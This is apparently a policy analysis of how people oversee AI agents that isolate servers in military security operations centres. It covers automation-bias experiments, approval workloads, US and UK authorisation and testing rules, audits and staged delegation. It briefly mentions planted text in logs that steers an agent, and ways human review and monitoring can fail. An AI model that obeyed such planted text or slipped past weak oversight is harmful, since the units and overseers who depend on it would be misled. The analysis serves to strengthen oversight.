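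On the logistics server, the missing detail might be that an administrator had scheduled a backup for two o'clock. An analyst who sees only "unusual administrator login, large outgoing transfer" has good reason to approve the isolation. LASR makes the related point that an AI's explanation of its own decision can hide faulty logic, so users need training to question it.

People have the same difficulty when they approve other people's work. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, describes Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, which ProPublica reported on in 2025. Engineers in China maintained government cloud systems, and escorts in the United States entered the changes for them to comply with Pentagon restrictions. The escorts had the authority to refuse a change, but they were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they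 were entering, so they had no good way of knowing when to refuse.

Analysts use AI to understand evidence when they have the choice. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors its clients' networks around the clock. All of them had volunteered, and 24 did first-line triage. The researchers sorted the queries by wording, subject and task, and grouped them into 532 conversations.

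About 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22% about writing or editing text, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from Australia's national science agency, describes most of the tasks as routine and low-risk. Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts used the model to make sense of data and made the important decisions themselves.

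The set-up partly explains that result. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's security systems, and company policy kept confidential data out of the queries. The model therefore could not propose an action, such as isolating a particular server, for analysts to approve. The researchers set out to describe how analysts behaved and did not assess whether the model's answers were right. A small group of keen users wrote a large share of the queries.

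The study therefore provides little evidence about how a soldier would treat an agent that has already read the logs and reached a conclusion, though it suggests what that soldier might find useful. Singh and colleagues recommend that investigation tools show analysts the evidence before any recommendation. For the logistics server, the screen would first show the login, the transfer and the backup schedule, so the analyst would form a view before seeing the recommendation to isolate the server.

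### Disagreeing when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, such as a proposal to isolate a healthy server. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example when a soldier never looks at traffic that NimbusAI ranked as harmless. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

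*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of the experiments with a military theme. Michael Horowitz is the official who worked on the revision of Directive 3000.09. The experiment covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden.

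In most rounds, the participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. For comparison, some rounds had no recommendation.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. With AI advice, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

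Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as showing that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so the lowest rate is not necessarily the best. The 16% is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1. The participants were members of the public whose only training in the task was five practice pictures.

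In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

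The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), but the trial totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. The 516 trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so they appear to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

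Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed trust, but the label carried no information about the quality of the advice, because the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right. Soldiers might respond in the same way to a supplier's claim that its agent is thoroughly tested.

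Automation bias is likely to be stronger on a real watch than in this experiment. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, while an analyst usually starts from the agent's proposal. The cadets could also see all the evidence in one picture, and their survey took about 12 minutes, whereas an analyst may be in the seventh hour of a night shift.

The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and a SOC would be unlikely to keep an agent that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Supervisors may therefore catch a smaller share of a better agent's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

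However, a trained analyst knows their own network far better than a cadet knows aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn found that skilled people deferred less. The experiments show that people with some military training can resist wrong advice on a simple task. They did not test errors of omission or produce an error rate that a commander could apply to a SOC.

Recent research with security staff has mostly relied on observation and interviews. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, researchers worked as analysts inside a SOC and watched colleagues use an AI agent as an assistant. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, for whom over-reliance on language models was a central concern. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit. Interviews and forum posts are good evidence of what practitioners worry about,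 but they cannot show how often an analyst approves a wrong action. Measuring that would take an experiment in which analysts judge realistic proposed actions, some of them wrong, at the pace of a normal shift.

### Authority to refuse

An analyst may spot a mistake and still be unable to stop it. Published rules rarely require a person's approval, so the analyst's authority comes mainly from the commander's orders. Those orders could allow the analyst to refuse any isolation they doubt, or to refuse only with proof that the agent is wrong. When the analyst has 48 seconds for each proposal, the second order amounts to an instruction to approve everything. Kahn and colleagues warn that such procedures can cause harm even if no individual operator is biased.

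Horowitz and Kahn give an example from 2003, when errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

However, a person with the authority to overrule a system can still make the wrong decision. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress. An analyst with full authority could likewise refuse to isolate a server that an intruder controls.

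Fear of blame may also influence the decision. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. An analyst who does nothing leaves the server connected if the agent needs approval, but lets the agent disconnect it if the analyst has only a veto. An analyst who fears blame might therefore leave an intruder alone under the first arrangement and let the agent cut off a unit's supplies under the second. Nobody seems to have tested this in a SOC, but the possibility is a reason to judge analysts on whether their decision was reasonable, whichever option they chose.

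### When approval is only a signature

Critics argue that at machine speed the premises fail so often that approval becomes a formality. According to the article in The Cipher Brief, there is little point in using the AI if the reviewer repeats its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. The article argues that people under pressure start to approve everything. Review then slows the force's response without adding safety, although it does provide a named person to hold responsible.

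The article's main military example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected combatants in Gaza. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and relied on lists they could not properly check. Kahn and colleagues dispute part of the early coverage. They think operators probably had more than seconds to decide, and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. On either account, much depended on choices other people made before the list reached the operator. In a SOC, the equivalent choice is how confident an agent must be before it proposes an isolation.

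Checking a conclusion can take much less work than reaching it, so the dilemma is less severe than it looks. An agent may search millions of log entries to connect the strange login with the outgoing data, while the analyst may need only one phone call to the administrator to show that the agent is wrong. The Cipher Brief's article accepts that reviewers sometimes catch errors, especially obvious ones that an AI is bad at recognising. Approval is therefore most useful when the analyst has a quick, decisive check and enough time to make it.

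Nelson's criticism is milder. He regards a human in the loop as a necessary but temporary safeguard that works well in low-risk, slower settings but may not keep up with AI agents. He wants it to be part of a broader system that includes continuous testing and transparency. The Australian guide recommends human approval for high-impact actions. This can be reconciled with Nelson's view, because the seriousness of an action determines whether approval is worth having, and the pace of events determines whether there is time for it. The logistics server is a difficult case because, during a large attack, the stakes are high and the analyst has very little time.

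### Making the check real

One reply to the critics is to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm. If 30 of the 600 proposals need approval, the analyst has 16 minutes for each, which is enough to ring the administrator and the unit. The agent would carry out the other 570 without approval, and someone would review a sample of them later.

This safeguard then depends on who picks the 30. If the agent does, it may class the logistics server as an ordinary machine, and the analyst will never see the proposal. A list that people write in advance is safer, but they have to update it as units move. The mission owner should be able to add servers to the list, because they are the person most likely to know when an obscure one has become vital. The number of serious cases can also jump during an attack, and an intruder who knows about the approval queue could fill it by setting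 off false alarms on important servers.

Another reply is to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. The SOC would plant wrong proposals among the real ones, with a safeguard so that approving one changes nothing on the network. If a team rejects 15 of 20 planted errors, its measured catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. If it rejects 150 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 69% to 81%. At six planted errors per shift, or 1% of the 600 proposals, a team would need about 33 shifts to reach 200.

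The catch rate is misleading by itself, because an analyst who refuses everything catches every planted error. The SOC would also have to count how often analysts refuse correct proposals. The planted errors need to resemble the agent's real mistakes as well, since a test with obvious errors would make the team look better than it is. Even so, a commander who learns that a team catches 40% of realistic errors at 48 seconds each and 90% at ten minutes would have a much better basis for setting the workload than any of the published experiments provide. (Those two percentages are invented.)

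Kahn and colleagues offer some support for training as a response, since the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. But they cannot say which part of a West Point education made the difference, or whether the academy simply attracts more careful people. When they accounted for group membership, participants' background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little AI background deferred to the AI more than people with almost none, so a short introductory course could conceivably make analysts more trusting. Practice at finding an agent's mistakes on the team's own network seems more promising than general lessons about AI.

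Analysts could also rotate between approving proposals and investigating incidents themselves. That would break up a monotonous task and maintain the skills they need to question the agent. But each handover can lose context, such as a colleague's knowledge that a backup is running late. The case for rotation in a military SOC is plausible, though it rests more on general reasoning about attention and skill than on trials with analysts.

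Singh and colleagues also mention delaying the AI's output so that people think for themselves first. Earlier research found that this can reduce over-reliance but risks people making too little use of good advice. In a SOC, the delay also uses up some of the time the AI was meant to save, so it suits the 30 serious proposals better than all 600.

Where none of this is practical, The Cipher Brief's article recommends that armed forces admit that the AI is making the decision and design their controls accordingly. Developers, testers and the commanders who decided what the system may do would then bear more of the responsibility. If an agent wrongly isolates the logistics server after an analyst has had six seconds to object, an inquiry should start with the people who gave the agent that permission and set the analyst's workload.

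## Approval before use and audit afterwards

An official has to approve an AI agent for use on the network before an engineer can give it permission to isolate servers. In the US military, this authorising official signs an authorisation to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. The Department of Defense had this rule well before AI agents existed, and its instruction in force in 2014 required an authorising official for every information system (DoD, 2014).

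An ATO mainly concerns whether intruders could get into a system, steal from it or disable it. The American process mostly leaves it to other documents and other people to address whether an agent picks the right server to isolate.

### How a US system gets its authorisation

DoD Instruction 8510.01 sets out the current procedure, the Risk Management Framework (DoD, 2022). In July 2025 the department's chief information officer (CIO) issued a guide to applying the framework to AI (DoD, 2025). The guide is advisory, so each part of the department may meet the underlying requirements in its own way. Suppose the Army wants to run the agent from the logistics-server example in one of its SOCs.

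The system's owner first categorises it by rating how much harm would follow if its information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. The agent reads logs from across the network that would be useful to an intruder, so a leak would probably rate as serious. However, the ratings concern the agent's own system. If the agent wrongly isolates the logistics server, the information that becomes unavailable belongs to another system with another owner. The guide tells owners to consider mission impact, but that unit's ammunition requests will be considered only if someone thinks of them when filling in the form.

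The ratings determine a starting set of security controls from a government catalogue, such as limits on who can log in, code review, and checks that nobody has tampered with the model. The owner can adapt the set but must record each departure from it, and may not use adaptation to skip steps or accept "unmanageable risks".

Next, the team puts the controls in place and tests them. It scans the software, fixes serious weaknesses, and retests the model in case the fixes changed how it works. It also gathers evidence about the model's origin and training, together with a list of the software's components.

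An assessor reviews the package, and the authorising official decides whether to approve the system. If the team cannot fix a serious weakness, the official can refuse, or approve the system with a written justification and a plan for dealing with the weakness. A system with too little evidence can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so two commands could reach different decisions about the same agent.

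After approval, the team monitors the system, installs security updates, scans for new weaknesses and reviews the controls at least once a year. An official may accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored, but only with a documented justification and an exception to policy.

An agent that searches thousands of machines at night looks very much like an intruder, which is a particular problem in a SOC. In the guide, DoD asks for a written agreement wherever an AI system connects to systems outside its own boundary, partly so that defenders don't mistake its activity for an attack. The agreement also creates a risk, because defenders who expect the agent's activity could miss an intruder who has taken it over.

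An authorising official can accept a risk that falls on someone else. To limit this, DoD's *DTM-20-164* (2020) required officials to coordinate cybersecurity risk decisions with the operational authorities those decisions affect, and to involve the forces that conduct cyber operations. On that principle, the people responsible for the unit's supplies should have a say before the agent is put into use.

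### Continuous authorisation

In 2025 the Department of War, as the current administration calls the Pentagon, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticised the older framework for relying on static checklists and manual work, which produced a "snapshot in time" and delayed new tools. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes live, and dashboards show its condition in real time.

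In July 2026 the DoW CIO still listed the older instruction in its policy library, alongside the 2025 AI guide. The construct therefore seems to change how the department wants to carry out authorisation more than who has to sign.

One of its ten principles is continuous authorisation, which the department was already using. With an ordinary ATO, an official approves a system as it stands and reconsiders it later. With a continuous one, the official relies on the team's development process and monitoring, so the team can release changes without waiting for a new decision each time. Among other things, the team has to show that it can continuously monitor and actively defend the system. In its 2025 guide, DoD had not yet defined what an AI system must do to qualify. In August 2026, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, pointed developers to criteria for "software factories", the teams and tools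 that produce software.

Continuous monitoring is an improvement for faults that a sensor can recognise, such as a missing security update or an altered setting. A wrong decision is harder to spot. The dashboard can show that the agent isolated a server at 02:04, but it cannot show that the server was healthy until someone has investigated and recorded the result. If nobody does, the dashboard will report no problem even if the agent is isolating the wrong machines.

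### Secure software and good decisions

The 2025 guide requires an authorisation to operate (ATO) for the system that hosts an AI model, but not for the model itself. The model goes through a security assessment instead, and the team adds the results to the host system's authorisation package. Adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", although the authorising official can demand one, and should if the risk has changed.

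The guide also states that "Authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance". Performance figures should inform the official's decision, but DoD leaves performance expectations to its 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit and to each organisation's plans for its own AI. The guide adds that the AI office and system owners will probably still have to set performance thresholds and decide how often to check performance.

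A sensible reason for this division is that cybersecurity officials know how to judge access controls and software flaws, but most have no special knowledge of how often a model mistakes a backup for data theft. If they had to certify both the agent's security and its accuracy, they might approve the accuracy without understanding it. But the division also allows an agent that is secure but inaccurate to reach the network without any one official accepting the combined risk.

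The two kinds of evidence overlap when an attacker plants text in a log to steer the agent, because a security weakness then leads to a bad decision.

| Question about the agent | Useful evidence | Main place for it |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider log in to its system? | Scans and tests of access controls | Authorisation |
| Can planted text steer it? | Simulated attacks on the model | Authorisation and performance testing |
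| How often does it isolate a healthy server? | Realistic incidents with known answers | Performance testing |
| Do analysts notice when it is wrong? | Trials with analysts at normal workload | Operational testing |

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a way to bring together the evidence for US defence AI. The team states its claims about the system and collects evidence for each one, from the origin of training data to cybersecurity test reports, then keeps that evidence current while the system is in use. For the logistics server, one claim might be that the agent isolates fewer than 1% of the healthy servers it examines. If no test supported that claim, an official would notice the gap more easily than in a thick package of scan results.

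### Testing before fielding

The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which helps a team improve a system while building it, from operational testing, which tests it with ordinary users in realistic conditions. DoD's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) covers developmental testing. Its subjects include emergent behaviour, which nobody designed, and calibrated trust. Calibrated trust means that people rely on the AI as much as its record justifies, and in a SOC this is as important as accuracy.

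The department's independent testing office has a manual on the second kind, DoD (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and took effect in December 2024. DoD (2023) summarises a more general policy that requires operational tests of cybersecurity to include representative users and a representative environment. These tests can involve network defenders, administrators, the help desk and realistic threats. That mix is well suited to testing an agent in a SOC, because the agent might mistake an administrator running a backup from another time zone for an intruder.

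Newer rules add to these tests. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports on a manual that sets procedures for cyber testing during development across all the department's systems. The September 2026 instruction "Accelerated Mission Software" also covers performance. It requires parts of the department to verify that an AI capability meets its benchmarks before deployment and to keep monitoring those benchmarks during use, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The instruction is about developing and managing software, so it is unclear how far this requirement applies to an agent that a SOC buys as a finished product.

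A convincing test of the logistics agent would need many harmless events as well as attacks. If testers run the agent on 299 independent, realistic harmless cases and it never wrongly isolates a server, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would get through all 299 only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). To show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, they would need 2,995 cases without an error.

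Even a 1% rate of wrongful isolation may be too high, because an agent that judges 600 harmless events in a shift would wrongly isolate about six machines. The testers would also have to run real attacks, because an agent that never isolates anything would pass a test made up only of harmless events. Trials with analysts take longer than replaying old incidents, and the proposed cut to the independent testing office's budget could leave little money for such trials.

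### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sees these steps mainly as a source of delay. In a strategy memorandum signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) lists ATOs, testing and certification among the areas where it must eliminate "blockers". The memorandum sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements. It also orders the AI office and the CIO to make it faster for one organisation to reuse another's ATO.

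Hegseth was blunter in a speech at SpaceX. According to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers to authorisation, testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". On this view, an official who delays an AI agent is also taking a risk with the network.

The memorandum directs the AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the forces can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and it makes the ability to meet that timetable a main criterion for buying models. This requires the capacity for rapid updates but doesn't oblige every SOC to change its model each month. None of the seven projects the memorandum names is specifically about defending networks, though one aims to spread agents through the department's ordinary work. The memorandum also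 has a classified annex.

The argument for speed has some merit in cyber defence. Attackers can use a new model on the day it appears, while a defender with last year's model may miss attacks that the new one would catch. A newer model might also resist planted text better. Some delays add nothing to safety, such as when a second command repeats tests that the first has done on the same software in the same conditions.

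But besides removing duplication, the memorandum directs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI's behaviour matches what its users intend. The memorandum applies this claim to military AI in general and offers no evidence for it. The claim may well be true of a tool that summarises alerts, but for an agent that can isolate servers, the balance of risks depends on how often the agent is wrong and which servers are affected.

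Federal law requires agencies to protect their systems, but much of the authorisation procedure comes from the department's own instructions, which the board could probably waive. The memorandum requires monthly reports on how fast the named projects deploy AI, and it ties future funding mainly to usage and "mission impact". If the AI office counted wrongful isolations as part of mission impact, programmes would have a reason to look for them. Otherwise, a heavily used agent would look like a success even if it often isolated the wrong machines.

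The AI office must also bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. This guidance appears to include the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the 2025 guide relies on for evidence of performance.

### When the model changes

If an ATO lasted three years and the supplier replaced the agent's model every three months, twelve models would run under one approval. The official who signed it would have seen test results for only the first model, unless someone sent the later models for review.

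Much of the authorisation still applies when the model is replaced. The same people can log in, the same boundary separates the host from other systems, and the agent's account has the same permissions. If those limits prevent the agent from accessing the logistics server, they do so whichever model is running. Evidence about behaviour does not carry over in the same way, because the 299 cases without an error tested the old model, and the new one may produce a different result from the same log.

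Testers have to compare which errors the old and new models make, as well as how many. Suppose the old model wrongly isolated 6 of 1,000 healthy servers in a test and the new one wrongly isolates 3. The new model makes half as many errors, but if the three servers it isolates are all logistics servers during backups, which the old model handled correctly, the deployed unit is worse off.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined whether Pentagon policy prepares buyers for such changes. It used a scenario about AI for targeting, so its findings apply to cyber defence only by analogy. It found that policy only partly covered monitoring, updates and re-authorisation. The main guidance on acquiring software left out useful provisions, so buyers had to assemble them from scattered documents. The paper warns of "procedural flattening", in which a team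 treats a major change of model as an ordinary software update and skips the checks on its performance. The 2025 guide makes that mistake easier by stating that a new model typically needs no new authorisation. The guide does require a security assessment of each model, which would catch some problems, but a vulnerability scan is unlikely to reveal a wrong judgement about a backup.

Authorisations could instead state in advance what would end them. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems, would give each one a named authoriser, an expiry date and conditions that invalidate it. Reassessment could then lead to renewal, restriction, escalation, repairs or a halt. A change of model could suspend the logistics agent's permission to isolate servers but leave it free to search logs. The proposal does not require a team to rerun every test, so the team could keep its evidence on access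 controls and repeat only the tests that depend on the model.

Under such a rule, a SOC could meet the 30-day target and still test properly. It could keep several thousand past incidents with known answers and test each new model on them automatically, perhaps in a day or two. That would leave most of the month for trials with analysts and examining new errors. The SOC would have to update the collection as attackers changed their methods, and keep part of it from suppliers so that they could not tune a model to pass. Building the collection takes far longer than 30 days, which is a good reason to start before the next model arrives.

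### Britain's JSP 936

British policy covers the AI's behaviour more directly. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across defence, from weapons to office systems, except for common office tools where the risk is low. Staff have to comply where the text uses "must", but a cover note describes the document as in many respects an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

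Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be. The rating determines who has to approve that use.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
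| Moderate or minor | The organisation that holds the budget, such as one of the services, which can delegate the decision |

Each of these budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer makes sure that every AI project has suitable assurance, meaning evidence that justifies confidence in the project. Managers of medium-risk and high-risk projects must inform the officer. When an AI system moves to another organisation, the officer there must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's executive board sends the second permanent under secretary an annual statement on its AI, with evidence that an auditor could check.

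JSP 936 is stricter about changes than the American guide. After an update, testers must check both old and new behaviour, in case the AI has lost an ability. Staff must also monitor performance in use and withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. If a British AI agent had isolated the logistics server during a backup, staff might have had to withdraw the agent, depending on the bounds the ministry had set.

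The policy also suggests that where AI replaces a human decision, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. To make this argument, a SOC would need to know how often its analysts isolate the wrong server in the same kinds of incident that the AI would handle.

The weakness of the rating is that staff assess the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place "and working as intended". If an analyst must approve each isolation, the agent may receive a moderate rating, which lets the organisation that wants the agent approve it. But an analyst with 48 seconds for each proposal may be a poor safeguard. Assuming that the analyst is effective lowers both the apparent risk and the seniority of the person who signs. *R-BED* would avoid this by counting only safeguards backed by evidence that they work.

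Outsiders cannot tell how the ministry would rate such an agent because the risk assessment toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936, which was not publicly available according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a tool that the ministry's research laboratory helped to create. The ministry reported on its own progress in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Each major organisation had appointed its responsible officer by then, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The appointments are a necessary first step, but they do not show whether an officer has ever stopped or changed a project. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examine the practical difficulties of applying the policy, based on the text of its requirements.

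### Audit by outsiders

Most people who approve a military AI tool work for the organisation that wants to use it, whereas an outside auditor does not need the tool and has no deadline for fielding it.

The Pentagon's inspector general works within the department but also reports to Congress. The inspector general could examine whether a command followed its own procedure when it authorised an AI agent, and whether officials had read the test results. By law, the secretary of defense can block an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be told. An audit of work on secret networks could fall under that exception.

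The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, is well placed to compare the services, for example by checking whether the Army and Navy accepted the same agent on very different evidence. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Congress can hold hearings, demand reports and withhold money. The 2026 defence act requires a framework for assessing AI models that could give auditors a common standard, and the incident records proposed in the 2027 bills would give them cases to study.

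In Britain, the National Audit Office examines for Parliament whether departments spend money economically, efficiently and effectively. It may not question the merits of a policy's objectives, so it would have to accept the decision to use AI in cyber defence. But it could check whether the annual statements under JSP 936 rest on sound evidence, and whether an agent has delivered the savings that justified buying it.

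If an audit takes a year and the SOC replaces its AI model every three months, the published report will describe a model that the SOC has since replaced several times. Auditors can avoid this problem by examining how the SOC handles changes of model. For example, they could pick twenty past replacements and check whether someone retested the agent before each one went live. A habit of skipping these tests carries over from one model to the next, so the finding would still be relevant when the report is published.

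Auditors would also need to check more than the paperwork, which might be in order, with a valid ATO, a complete package and an annual check of every control, even if the agent had isolated the wrong server every week. To judge the agent's decisions, they would have to sample isolations from the activity logs and establish independently whether each machine was under attack. They would also need to sample cases in which the agent did nothing, because an intruder it missed leaves no isolation to review. For the logistics server, they would want to know which model was running at two o'clock that morning, who had tested it, and whether the test included a backup.

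## Letting AI agents act alone in stages

A command can also use an agent's past decisions to determine how much it may do next. Under graduated delegation, an agent starts with little authority and gains more as people check its work. The logistics agent might spend its first months searching logs, then propose isolations for an analyst to approve, then isolate office laptops by itself, and only later isolate servers that deployed units depend on. Before each new step, someone has to decide that the agent's record justifies it.

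When an agent is allowed to act alone in stages, an early mistake does little damage because the agent can't do much yet. The command also gets evidence of how the agent performs on its own network, which a supplier's test can't provide. Whether the method works depends on what the command counts as a good record and how well that record applies to the next task.

### Task Force Lexington

The most detailed public example comes from US Army Cyber Command. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten civilians and service members under a lieutenant colonel, to build and train AI agents. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, revealed the group at a conference in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Almost everything public about it comes from his remarks there and at a second conference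 in October, so the many articles amount to roughly one source. Eubank was also speaking partly to companies whose help the Army wants.

The task force gives each agent the work role of a human specialist, such as data engineer or host analyst, and Eubank says it trains agents to the standard that people in those roles must meet. It took about 45 days to produce agents that mimic human workflows. Each agent has a job qualification record, which for a soldier lists the skills they must demonstrate before working unsupervised. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that an agent gets a mission only after its qualification is approved. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) says that a person then watches the agent work, and the team corrects and retrains it if it makes a mistake.

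The agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they work on the Army's part of the DODIN. There, human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to another task, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements". By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents and was sharing its tools with other organisations, including DCDC.

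Eubank's staff meet daily to set the agents' guardrails. For each task, they ask whether the agent can do it alone or a person should still check it, MeriTalk (2026) reports. A governance board within the command makes that decision, according to Ceder, a Military Times reporter. No other published account appears to mention the board. Both of the options Ceder describes involve an agent working without a person, but the board is presumably choosing between supervised and unsupervised work. The command has not published the board's membership or the track record an agent needs before it can work alone. It is also unclear whether a mission owner, such as the unit that depends on the logistics server, has any say.

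Eubank said in October that all the agents' work had a human in the loop. He also said that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and in August he had described people as both "in and on the loop". The daily check may be an extra safeguard on top of a person approving each action beforehand. But if it is the main safeguard, an agent could isolate the logistics server at two in the morning and leave it offline until the next check-in. The arrangement may well differ between tasks, since an agent that only searches logs hardly needs approval for every search.

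### Who accepts the risk

In August Eubank said the command had not let any of the agents "assume risk on their own behalf". Accepting risk means deciding, with the authority to do so, to proceed although harm remains possible. Strictly speaking, the command could never hand that decision to software, which can't answer to a superior for the result. But a commander can accept the risk of a whole class of actions in advance and let the agent decide which cases belong to that class.

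Suppose the area commander lets the agent isolate any server when the agent is at least 95% confident of an intrusion. The commander has then accepted the risk of every isolation under that order, including isolating the logistics server, without hearing of any of them. This delegated risk acceptance keeps a person responsible, but that person knows much less about each case than an analyst who approves isolations one at a time.

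Eubank told the October conference that the command wants to "incrementally reduce" the guardrails, which come from what human operators have learned over the years. The Army had already discussed doing so in April, after its exercise with technology companies, which simulated a Pacific crisis in 2027. Eubank wanted a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents after the exercise, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might tolerate more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

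There is good reason to give AI agents more authority in wartime, because waiting for approval does more harm when many attacks arrive at once. But an agent would then get its widest authority in conditions where nobody had watched it work. In the exercise, the imagined enemy continuously adapted its attacks to the Army's defences, whereas an agent's peacetime record may consist mostly of routine activity. The exercise was a seminar in which executives offered suggestions, so it couldn't show how agents would perform against such attacks. Before the Army gives agents more authority in wartime, it should test them in realistic exercises at that level of authority.

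### Project Griffin

Project Griffin, the Army's effort to obtain agents that respond to intruders automatically, grew out of the April exercise. Its core would be a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. According to the Army's call for proposals, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON would take in alerts, separate real threats from false positives, and isolate machines or block traffic when suspicious behaviour meets set thresholds. Lawrence reported in August that its commands would cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching.

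The Army received 108 submissions and narrowed them to ten companies, then two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Pugh expected to announce the awards on 16 October, but the announcement came ten days later, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. No test results or further awards appear to have been announced since.

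These awards cover what Pugh calls the "take action" element. In August he said agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". By October he was describing agents that would respond autonomously within limits that an operator sets, or together with the operator. Eubank, whose command will run the system, said the open question was whether people were ready to let an agent act.

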